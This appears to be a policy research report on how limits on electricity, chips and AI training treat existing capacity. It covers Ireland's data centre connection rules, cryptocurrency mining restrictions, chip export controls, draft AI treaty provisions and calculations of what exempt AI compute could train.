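It is hard to tell whether the halt reduced growth, because the answer depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or gigawatt-hours. Data centres' electricity use grew by 22.8% a year over the four years to 2021 and by 17.6% a year over the next four, but the amount added rose from 2,250 GWh in the first period to 3,651 GWh in the second. Without the halt, data centres would have used about 9,100 GWh in 2025 if the earlier percentage rate had continued, or about 6,300 GWh if they had added the same amount as in the first period. They actually used 7,663 GWh.

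So a before-and-after comparison cannot show even the direction of the effect. Percentage growth tends to fall as an industry gets bigger, which supports the lower guess, but global demand for AI computing rose sharply after 2022, which supports the higher one. A convincing estimate would need a comparison with a similar country that kept connecting data centres. Even then, the halt's effect would take years to appear, because the projects it stopped in 2022 would have drawn most of their power later.

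An upper bound on what the exemption allowed is easier to estimate. If the regulator had frozen every data centre at its 2021 consumption and everyone had obeyed, total use over 2022–25 would have been about 10,200 GWh lower, which is more than data centres used in all of 2025. Nobody proposed such a freeze, and it would have overridden signed contracts. A milder rule might have spared connected data centres but made unbuilt projects reapply. Its effect cannot be calculated from the published totals, which do not separate those two groups.

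### Contracts that owners have not yet used up

The exempt group's electricity use can still grow a great deal. When the CRU announced new rules in December 2025, it published an EirGrid forecast that covered only demand already under contract. Data centres would use 14.6 terawatt-hours in 2034, nearly double the 7.7 terawatt-hours that the CSO metered in 2025, and their share of national demand would rise from 22% in 2024 to 31% in 2034.

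However, the forecast may be too high, because it put use in 2025 at 9.4 terawatt-hours, about 23% more than the meters recorded. Part of this gap may arise because EirGrid's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026-2035 Inputs & Assumptions for Ireland* groups data centres with other "new technology loads" on dedicated high-voltage connections. If the forecast's growth rate of about 5% a year is right and only its starting point is wrong, use in 2034 would be about 11.9 terawatt-hours. The contracts therefore allow use to grow by somewhere between 55% and 90% without any new connections.

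Press reports suggest it could come sooner. The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed power usage of entire country* (2026) reports that projects that already have permission to connect will take the share above 30% within five years. The newspaper's *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee heard projections in September of about 35% by 2035.

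These forecasts are possible because so much contracted capacity is unused. Data centres and similar loads have about 2,100 megavolt-amperes under contract, according to GridBeyond, an energy company citing EirGrid's latest assessment. A megavolt-ampere of connection capacity is roughly equivalent to a megawatt. Data centres' consumption averaged about 875 megawatts in 2025, or some 42% of the contracted capacity. The forecast for 2034 averages about 1,670 megawatts, or 79%. Both percentages are rough, since the contracts also cover loads that are not data centres and a site needs some capacity above its average use.

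Ireland's unused contracts are much like the fallow fields around Phoenix, whose owners kept the right to irrigate them and later did. But Irish officials know the size of the unused right at each site. EirGrid estimates each site's final use from its current use and from what is typical for that customer or for sites of that size, rather than assuming that every site will use its full contract. It also checks whether the owners' growth forecasts are plausible. This is about the most careful method of estimating an exempt group's future output in any of this report's cases. The 2025 figure it produced now looks too high, so the method has so far erred on the cautious side.

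The halt was meant to secure the electricity supply but has not yet done so. The system needs about 1,010 megawatts of further capacity in 2026 under normal assumptions and 1,420 under harsher ones, according to the assessment that GridBeyond summarises. Under normal assumptions, it meets the reliability standard only from 2029, with the help of a new interconnector and new gas plants. Exempt data centres and the slow delivery of new power stations both contribute to the shortage, but the assessment does not quantify their shares.

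### Newcomers that turned to the gas network

Some developers who could not get an electricity connection turned to gas. Gas Networks Ireland, which runs the gas grid, told a senator that it was "contractually obligated" to connect 11 data centres that could not access the electricity grid, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gas Networks Ireland will connect 11 data centres to gas grid*. It had completed fewer than three of those connections at the time. Data Centre Review's *Data centres could have gas supplies cut under new Irish rules* later reported that 17 planned data centres had applied for gas connections.

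Their combined peak demand for gas could equal that of six 500-megawatt power stations. At similar efficiency, that much gas could generate about 3,000 megawatts, more than three times the average load of all data centres on the electricity grid in 2025. The gas network could cope in an ordinary winter. In severe cold, the operator's modelling suggests a shortfall of 9–18% as the new demand arrives over six or seven years, unless somebody builds more entry capacity than is now planned.

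The price formula leaves out this kind of leakage, in which the capped developers themselves moved to an uncapped source of energy and exempt operators had no part. Its eventual size is unknown because an application costs far less than a data centre and many applicants never build. The CSO's figures would probably not include it either, since a data centre that generates its own electricity from gas does not need to buy that electricity through a meter. The regulator has proposed that large new gas customers accept interruptions at times of extreme demand, but it would exempt gas-fired generators that sell into the electricity market.

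### An exemption that stops at the contracted amount

Ireland replaced the 2021 criteria with firmer rules in December 2025, and EirGrid put them into effect in May 2026. A new data centre of 10 megavolt-amperes or more must now provide generation or storage to match its full connection capacity, and within six years it must get at least 80% of its electricity from additional Irish renewables. Grid operators reject any application in an area without spare capacity.

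According to Philip Lee, owners of data centres that already have connections keep their agreements on the old terms, but an owner who asks for more capacity must meet the new rules for the extra amount. In the earlier example, the owner with a contract for 100 megawatts may still use all of it. To reach 120, that owner must provide generation and renewables for the last 20, and in a constrained area the grid operator will refuse the request. The exemption is therefore capped at the contracted capacity. This limits growth more tightly than American law did for old coal boilers, whose owners could often run them for more hours without losing their exempt status.

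The clause limits power rather than computing, however, so it does not stop an owner from installing faster chips. That does not matter for the Irish grid, but the clause would have to be changed to limit training compute.

The 2025 cut-off date was also easy to foresee, because the regulator had published a draft in February, ten months ahead. Anyone who applied before 12 December stayed under the 2021 criteria, though rushing may have had little point because those criteria had produced hardly any offers. The new rules exempt data centres below 1 megavolt-ampere from the requirements on generation and renewables, and they forbid developers to split a larger project into pieces that size to qualify.

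Exempt owners can still face new rules. EirGrid has proposed that data centres stay connected during brief grid faults, because several switching to backup power at once could cause a sudden imbalance of more than 1,150 megawatts. KPMG says the eventual solution will affect both current and future data centres. Officials can apparently impose technical duties on the exempt group more easily than they can take back its capacity.

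In the longer run newcomers may matter more than the exempt group. The Irish Times reports that a government-backed policy is meant to accommodate up to 5.8 gigawatts of additional data centres by 2040, close to the highest demand ever recorded for the whole country. That is nearly five times the gap between contracted capacity and present average use, which is about 1.2 gigawatts. Hannah Daly, an energy researcher at University College Cork, and her co-author say the figure for 2040 came from consultation with interested parties and is not a forecast. Three environmental groups are challenging the new connection rules in the High Court, which has scheduled a hearing for May 2027.

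### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers around the clock, earn money in proportion to the calculations they perform, and can set up wherever electricity is cheap. Governments began limiting their connections to the grid several years before the current debate about AI data centres.

In December 2022 British Columbia suspended new electricity connections for cryptocurrency miners for 18 months, and it later extended the suspension. According to the provincial government, this stopped 21 projects that had requested 1,403 megawatts. The suspension exempted 273 megawatts of projects that were already running or at an advanced stage of connection. Like Ireland, the province exempted some operators that had not yet opened, but it had counted the exempt capacity beforehand. The exempt projects could use at most 16% of the total power requested by the exempt and stopped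 projects, so even a large error in predicting their use would have added little demand.

The line between advanced and early projects still caused a dispute. Conifex, a forestry company with two of the suspended projects, challenged the decision in court and lost in 2024. The 273 megawatts is the connection capacity that the province allowed the exempt miners, so only their metered load could show whether they stayed within it. A mine already running at full power has little room to expand unless its owner gets a bigger connection. Exempt miners should therefore grow less than exempt Irish data centres, which had years of unused capacity.

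Québec instead set an authorised demand for its miners, using a deadline in March 2022, and charges more for electricity above that amount. The exempt quantity is again fixed, but operators can pay to exceed it. The higher price holds them back only while mining is not too profitable. In an invented example, a miner earns 12 cents from each kilowatt-hour and pays 6 cents for authorised use and 16 cents for anything more. It would lose 4 cents on each extra kilowatt-hour, so it stays within its allotment. If the price of bitcoin doubles, it earns 24 cents, gains 8 cents on each extra kilowatt-hour, and will use as much as its connection can carry. Because a penalty price stops working when profits rise, it is a doubtful tool for an industry growing as fast as AI.

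A New York State law of November 2022 barred the state's environmental regulator for two years from issuing new air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that supply cryptocurrency mines on site. Existing plants could renew their permits only if this would not increase the electricity used for mining. Few of the exemptions described so far exclude growth in this way.

Mining also shows how quickly computing equipment can move. When China banned it in 2021, without exempting anyone, the country's recorded share of bitcoin mining fell from the largest in the world to zero by July, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By August the United States had the largest share, at about 35%. The computing power devoted to bitcoin mining worldwide recovered within the year. By the autumn China's share had apparently returned to around a fifth, presumably because some miners had carried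 on in secret. A country that exempts chips its companies already own should expect those chips to move abroad too, at least where owners can sell or ship them. They would probably move more slowly, because AI data centres need fast networks and heavy cooling and so are harder to relocate than mining machines.

### Pauses in American states in 2026

By 2026 several American states were considering general pauses on data centres. New York's order also puts applications to expand existing ones on hold, which blocks the most obvious way for an exempt owner to grow. It does not stop an owner from filling an existing building or installing faster chips. Maine's legislature passed a bill for a pause, but the governor vetoed it, so there was never an exempt group to observe there.

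The New York pause is too recent to provide useful evidence of what exempt owners do. Application dates should soon show whether developers rushed to apply before the order. If the pause only moves projects, connection requests should rise in neighbouring states with similar electricity prices. Neither sign would be conclusive alone. Developers often request connections in several places before choosing one, so a request dropped in New York but kept in Pennsylvania may be for a project that would have gone to Pennsylvania anyway.

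### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. The controls limit new deliveries but, in effect, largely exempt the chips that Chinese companies already have. Each expected revision gave buyers a reason to stock up beforehand.

After the 2022 rule, Nvidia sold slower versions of its chips in China that stayed just within the limits. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 of one such chip, the A800, for delivery that year at a cost of $1 billion, and a further $4 billion of chips for 2024. People close to the companies linked the purchases to fear of new controls. In October the US government extended the rule to the A800. It had planned to allow 30 days before the change took effect, but six days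 after announcing it, officials told Nvidia that it applied immediately. The Wall Street Journal then reported that about $5 billion of orders for the next year were at risk.

Something similar happened in 2025 with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. In April the US government began to require a licence to export them, though it later let sales resume. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to late April show $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the requirement and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. The orders therefore greatly overstate how many chips the buyers received. They also overstate the effect of the expected rule, because many firms needed chips to run a popular model that the Chinese company DeepSeek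 had released in January.

Stockpiling can be larger for components, which are easier to store than complete AI systems. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had collected about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted exports of that too in December 2024. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. An exemption for chips made before a cut-off date would not cover chips assembled later from old parts, but a loosely worded exemption might.

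Smuggling adds to the stock of chips after the cutoff date. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about where chips go after they leave the factory. Smuggling also makes the exemption harder to evaluate, because a chip bought lawfully in 2023 and one smuggled in a year later can be the same model, and a count of the chips in Chinese data centres would include both.

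## How AI rules and treaty proposals treat existing compute

Unlike American export controls, proposals to limit AI training mostly cover the chips that companies already have. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and listed compute limits for four of them. None of the four appears to exempt existing chips, although some give little detail about how the limit would apply to them. Rules that spare existing models or operators, such as the EU's AI Act, do not limit training.

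### Existing chips in the draft treaty

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed provisions on existing hardware. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run applies regardless of the chips' age, and a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it.

The draft controls existing chips through a rule on clusters, which it defines as AI chips that are in the same place, connected by fast links, or working together on the same task. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition's technical body. The rule would cover three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building.

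Governments have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. They must update the register at least every 90 days and get approval before anyone moves a chip. Private owners can keep their chips. Large data centres can usually stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Small clusters move to larger sites, and their owners use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

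The draft also includes several rules that keep old chips in the count. Owners may not split up a cluster to get below the threshold. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. A country that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and either disable its covered clusters or transfer them to a place the coalition's leading members approve.

Under the draft, owners who keep their chips must leave them switched off if inspectors cannot establish that the site is free of prohibited training. This could affect today's chips most, because they lack secure ways to report what they are doing. If later chips have such features built in, the draft could restrict old chips more than new ones, the reverse of grandfathering.

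Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents can stay outside the declared facilities. This exemption depends on the group's size, so it covers new chips as well as old ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which training needs approval, and two years to perform 10^24. The technical body can also allow larger training runs for particular purposes, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Military and intelligence sites may get less intrusive inspections, but the limit still applies to them.

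### Reasons for including old chips

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from old chips depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A secret project that needs 10,000 chips can use 10,000 old ones whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million. They are responding to the objection that tracking down old chips is difficult and soon becomes pointless, because new chips will greatly outnumber them.

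They also think voluntary registration would fail, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Remote monitoring has a similar problem, since an owner can decline to install the software. Inspectors therefore need to know where the chips are.

The draft deals with sunk investment by letting owners keep running existing AI models on their chips and by providing for compensation. Governments could buy chips outright or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips to monitored sites. In the United States, the government could also take chips for public use if it paid for them. These measures address much of the fairness argument for grandfathering without letting anyone exceed the limit. They help less if a company bought its chips to train larger models, unless the compensation also covers the loss of that use.

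Scher and colleagues considered going further by requiring countries to destroy existing chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its AI industry, which would give others much longer to respond. They decided this did not clearly justify losing the benefits of current AI systems, provided that governments can track the chips and check how owners use them.

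Some arms control treaties have restricted existing weapons, and others have exempted them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, a model for parts of their draft, lets countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep nuclear weapons, while its other members promise not to acquire any.

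The AI draft does not copy that exemption. Its training limit applies to the United States and China too, although both get a veto over important decisions. Exempting them would defeat the limit's purpose, because most of the leading AI developers are there.

### A staged introduction

An appendix to the draft sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. Officials would begin monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest. Most AI chips are in a few large facilities, so most would come under monitoring quickly.

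The timetable delays monitoring, but the limit applies from the first day. An owner willing to break the rules could exceed it before monitoring starts. At the speed the draft assumes, just under 1,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. If nobody monitored them until day 100, they could reach almost nine times the limit. Just under 10,000 chips could do about the same by day 10, and just under 100 chips could reach about six times the limit in two years. Clusters of 100,000 chips need less than three hours to reach the limit, which is a good reason to monitor them first.

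The two-year period for small clusters conflicts with the 120 days in the draft's main text. A longer period is probably more realistic because small clusters are harder to find. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staging gives governments more chances to hide chips. They note that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because those were hard to detect.

In another appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path by which governments could gradually reach such an agreement. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and making limited declarations about them. Next they would exchange confidential yearly reports that included data centre locations and capacities, and notify each other before major training runs. They would then negotiate the training limit and test ways to verify it before it took effect.

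The early stages do not limit chip purchases, so the existing stock could grow considerably in the meantime. But the agreement would give companies little reason to rush their purchases, because chips bought before it took effect would get no special treatment.

### A separate limit for existing models

The draft restricts existing models less than existing chips. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using those models but can prevent large modifications, so the draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so one further run at the limit would add only about 3% to its training compute.

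This effectively exempts the original training of existing models. No new model can become exempt after the agreement takes effect, and the limit on further training restricts how much the exempt models can improve. A developer could still benefit from finishing a very large model just before that date, because the draft does not stop people from running it afterwards. The draft therefore gives companies little reason to rush to buy chips but some reason to rush to train models. Nobody has tested this, but the same incentive leads companies to build plants before a cut-off date.

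Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, limiting further training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people use the model, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to adopt the agreement early.

The definitions also have no rule for adding up successive training runs. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same old model would total 9 × 10^23, although each would be within the limit. Inspectors could block these runs, because every run above 10^22 needs their approval. Runs just below 10^22 need no approval, however, and eleven of them would exceed 10^23. Drafters could close this gap by setting one total for all further training of each model.

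### What the other proposals would do with existing hardware

Two of the other proposals, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and co-authors, 2025) and Anthony Aguirre's plan, prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence or registration above 10^25. Aguirre's plan begins with the American request, described earlier, to stop "new" training runs. When he published his figures, no known model had used as much as 10^27 FLOP. A limit that high avoids most disputes about existing models because none of them exceeds it, but it also permits training runs a thousand times larger than the draft treaty does.

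According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan by Miotti and co-authors also prohibits computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of 10,000 H100s. Existing sites would find this harder to meet than a limit on training runs, which an owner can meet by running smaller jobs on the same machines. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents already exist. If the speed limit applied to a whole site, they would be in breach on the day it took effect, and their owners would have to divide them up, slow them down or obtain an exemption. Pressure for an exemption would probably be much stronger than under a training limit.

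Koopmanschap and Barten list several controls in the plan that could apply to existing chips, including a register of chip locations, inspections and remote off-switches. The plan also requires a licence for changes that increase an existing model's capabilities, however little computing power they take, so it could cover improvements that a FLOP limit would not. But a regulator would have to judge whether a change increased capability, much as American officials had to judge whether work on a power plant was a major modification.

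Aguirre would use controls in the hardware. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep working. He expects that software and firmware updates could add many of these controls to existing chips, but stronger controls would require new generations of chips. He would also limit how fast developers can run a model, whether old or new.

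The fourth proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), considers how to stop large training runs by controlling chips and their supply. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as its strict limit, but the paper mentions that figure only as an example of what regulatory proposals often use. It proposes that an expert panel revise the limit as training methods improve.

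Al Ramiah and colleagues describe three ways to control chips that owners already have:

- Under offline licensing, each chip may perform a set number of operations and then stops or slows down until its owner gets a new licence. A firmware update could add this within about a year, but skilled owners might tamper with it or forge licences.
- A sealed module attached to an existing chip could count its operations and shut it down at a limit. This would be harder to defeat, but it needs several years of research.
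- Regulators could require slow cables between groups of chips, which would make large training runs harder without altering the chips. Recent methods of distributed training need about a hundredth as much data capacity between groups, so this control is losing its effect.

Their account of offline licensing is not entirely consistent. They rate it as easy to add to existing chips, but elsewhere they say a similar system depends on manufacturers building the necessary features into future hardware. If offline licensing can be added to only some old chips, the rest would be exempt in practice even though the law covered them.

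Finding existing chips is another problem. Scher and colleagues observe that some plans have no provision for locating them, while others seem to depend on someone having already done so. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the plans by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues have no measures for detecting hidden facilities. An owner who hides chips or refuses an update could then keep training without the limits that bind compliant owners. This would in effect be an exemption, but unlike a legal one, it would favour the least cooperative owners, and officials would have no list of who had it.

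### Rules that spare existing models or operators

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which is partial grandfathering in Huber's sense. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra safety duties but does not prohibit the training. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can change this threshold without the full approval of the European Parliament.

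The Act is more lenient toward existing high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Systems already on the market when the duties for this category begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. As with American coal boilers, owners have a reason to avoid such changes. Postponing the start of the duties also enlarges the exempt group, because systems sold in the meantime qualify.

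The American AI Diffusion Framework came closer to a cap on computing power that exempts certain operators. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, but in May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. For most countries, the framework limited imports of advanced AI chips to about 50,000 H100-equivalents over 2025–27. The limit applied to new shipments, so chips already in a country did not count towards it.

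Companies that the US government had validated as secure could import chips outside the country limits. Validation depended on where a company was based and whether it met security requirements, not on whether it was operating before a cut-off date. The large American cloud companies were still well placed to qualify.

The framework also limited the exempt group. A company with the broadest kind of validation could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one restricted country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore put 70,000 in one country, more than that country's entire ordinary allowance. The percentage limit kept companies from moving most of their chips abroad but, unlike a fixed cap, let the number abroad rise as they grew.

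A US federal bill proposed in 2026 would halt new data centres, and some states have considered doing the same. Such a halt would not by itself limit training at existing sites. Its effect on existing AI compute would depend on whether "new" covered extensions to existing buildings and faster chips installed in them.

The table compares how the limits and rules treat what already exists.

| Text | Limit | Existing chips | Existing sites | Existing operators | Existing models |
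|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | No training run above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 | Under the limit; groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents can stay unmonitored | Large sites stay in place with monitoring; small clusters move | No exemption | People can keep running them; 10^23 FLOP limit on each further training run |
| Plan by Miotti and co-authors | No training run above 10^27 FLOP; speed limit of 10^19 FLOP per second | Location register; no known exemption | No known exemption from the speed limit | Developers need licences | Licence needed for changes that increase capability |
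| Aguirre's plan | No training run above 10^27 FLOP; speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running models | Software and firmware updates where possible | Remote permission for clusters above about 1,000 H100s | No exemption | Earlier training counts towards the limit; speed limit applies |
| Proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, given as an example | Licensing through firmware, or added modules | Possible limits on connections between chips | No known exemption | No separate limit on further training |
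| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP, but no cap | No cap | No cap | No general exemption | General-purpose models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply |
| AI Diffusion Framework (rescinded) | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country over 2025–27 for most countries | Did not count towards the limit | No limit on chips already installed | Validated companies outside country limits, with limits of their own | No cap on training |
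| US federal bill of 2026 | Halt on new data centres | A construction halt alone sets no limit | Can keep operating under a construction halt | Can keep using existing sites | A construction halt alone sets no limit |

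## Calculations: what exempt AI compute could do under a training limit

None of these texts combines a training limit with a general exemption for existing chips, so the calculations below are illustrations based on stated assumptions. They show how much training legacy AI compute could do, not how much its owners would choose to do. Most use the limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

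### One exempt cluster

Assume that each H100-equivalent has a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and that training achieves 40% of it. A cluster of 100,000 then performs:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed, the cluster passes the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. In 90 days, or roughly 7.8 million seconds, it performs 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 310 times the limit.

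An owner could break the limit with far less. About 320 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and 80 would reach it in a year. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, 320 H100s would cost about $10 million.

The assumed speed is on the low side. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia rates at nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100. Scher and colleagues assume 50% of that rate in their cost estimates, which would make every result here about 2.5 times larger. But no cluster trains every hour of the day. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a demand-side estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, assumes that training clusters are busy 80% of the time, which would lower the 90-day figure to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

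### How much compute already exists

Koopmanschap and Barten describe Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million as a number of chips, but an Epoch analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, gives it as the world total in H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. The difference matters if a clause is based on the number of chips, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

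One per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is 202,000. Under the same assumptions, these would perform about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 2,500 training runs at the limit or one run at 2,500 times the limit.

The stock is already bigger than that. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), suppliers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of the year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian summary of Li's findings, iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), dates this growth to the year ending in the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million by mid-2026, though both inputs are rounded estimates. Epoch AI says most of its figures could be wrong by a factor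 of about 1.5 in either direction.

Drafters would also have to decide when a chip counts as existing. A clause that exempted every chip sold by mid-2026 would cover about 31 million H100-equivalents. A clause that exempted only chips running in a data centre by then would cover about 25 million if installation takes three months, or 20 million if it takes six.

### What a year's notice would add

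Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppliers sold about 19 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. If the trend continues, they will sell 48 million in the next year, and the cumulative total will reach 79 million.

Suppose a government announced in mid-2026 that it would exempt all chips sold before mid-2027. The exempt stock would be two and a half times as large on the cut-off date as on the day of the announcement, even if the announcement prompted no extra purchases. A drafter who estimated the exempt stock from the latest available total would therefore seriously underestimate it. With three months' notice instead of a year's, the stock would grow by only about 8 million.

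Growth may slow. If sales stayed at the past year's level, the stock would reach only 50 million by mid-2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that Nvidia's customers expect to double their demand next year, but Nvidia's supply chain can support growth of only about 70%. If the whole industry's dollar sales grew by 70%, and computing power per dollar improved at its historical rate of 30% a year, the stock would reach about 74 million.

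Tight supply also limits how many extra chips buyers could get by rushing to beat the cut-off date. Chinese companies facing export controls ordered far more chips than they received, and a worldwide rush would probably have the same result. Buyers would compete for chips that Nvidia and its rivals would have sold anyway, so the announcement would mainly change who held the exempt chips. If the clause also exempted chips already on order, supply would no longer limit the exempt stock, which could grow as fast as buyers could sign contracts. Ireland's exemption similarly covered unbuilt data centres.

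### How failure, scarcity and better algorithms change the stock

An exemption for chips should eventually expire as the chips wear out. Epoch AI says a typical AI chip probably lasts three to six years, but it calls exact figures controversial. Its sales totals do not subtract retired chips.

The existing stock is very young. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, which implies it was about 3.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2024. About 62% of the mid-2026 stock was therefore less than a year old, and 88% less than two years old. Few of these chips would reach the end of a six-year life during the first four years of an exemption.

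Better training methods have the opposite effect. Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute rises rapidly over time. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. It shows how many H100-equivalents using mid-2026 methods would match the exempt stock. All figures are in millions and assume that every chip stops working at the same age.

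| Years after a mid-2026 cut-off | Chips last three years | Chips last six years | Six-year chips with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| 1 | 28 | 31 | 62 |
| 2 | 19 | 31 | 120 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 240 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 440 |
| 5 | 0 | 19 | 610 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At that rate of progress, the stock's effective power would stay constant only if owners lost half their chips every year. The draft treaty's limit on algorithm research would slow that progress. Better methods also help capped developers, so they do not change how many times larger an exempt run can be than a capped one. But they could let an exempt cluster train a much more capable model in its fifth year than in its first.

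In practice, chips fail at different ages. If 10% failed each year, 73% would remain after three years and 53% after six. These losses would substantially reduce total exempt training but would do little to stop individual runs from exceeding the limit, because a cluster of 100,000 chips needs only about 0.3% of the present stock.

Owners often retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. Scarcity delays retirement, just as higher prices for new cars kept old cars on the road. Epoch estimates that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply.

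In an invented example, a chip costs $0.60 an hour to power, house and maintain. It earns $2 an hour when new, and its earnings fall by 25% a year as better chips arrive. The owner switches it off after 4.2 years, when its earnings no longer cover these costs. If its earnings were 30% higher throughout, the owner would keep it running for 5.1 years.

A training limit could extend the life of exempt chips further. If only exempt chips may carry out large training runs, new chips do not compete with them for that work, so the rent they earn from it need not fall. Owners might then keep repairing them until spare parts ran out.

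### Exempting chips, sites, operators, models or runs

The table compares the five kinds of exemption. The last column shows how much hardware each could cover two years after the cut-off date, assuming a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on that date.

| What is exempt | Replacement with newer chips | Use by outsiders | Does it end by itself? | Exempt hardware after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
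| Chip | No | Yes, by renting or buying | Yes, as chips fail | At most 100,000 |
| Site | Yes | Yes, by renting | No | About 180,000 with the same power supply |
| Operator | Yes | Depends on who counts as the operator | No | About 1.6 million at OpenAI's recent growth rate |
| Model | Yes | Yes, if anyone can download it | No, though the model becomes outdated | No limit |
| Run in progress | Only if the run can move to other chips | Not normally | Yes, when the run ends | None if the run has ended |

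The site figure comes from OpenAI's disclosures. Its data centres' power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, so each megawatt supported about a third more computing every year. A site that kept its power supply but replaced its chips at that pace would have 1.8 times its original computing power after two years and 4.2 times after five. Replacing all its old chips could raise it much faster. The sites are easy to list, though. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 of them hold 44% of the world's AI compute.

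If existing operators were exempt, the amount of exempt compute would grow as they expanded. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it quadrupled its compute each year for two more years, it would have 28 million, more than the world had bought by the end of 2025. Epoch doubts that the largest developers can keep growing so much faster than chip production. But a limit that discouraged capped developers from buying chips would leave more for exempt ones.

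The law would also have to specify whether the operator is the company that owns the hardware or the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Exempting those five owners would have covered about 14 million H100-equivalents, while exempting the five developers that Epoch tracks would have covered the 6 million they used, including those they rented.

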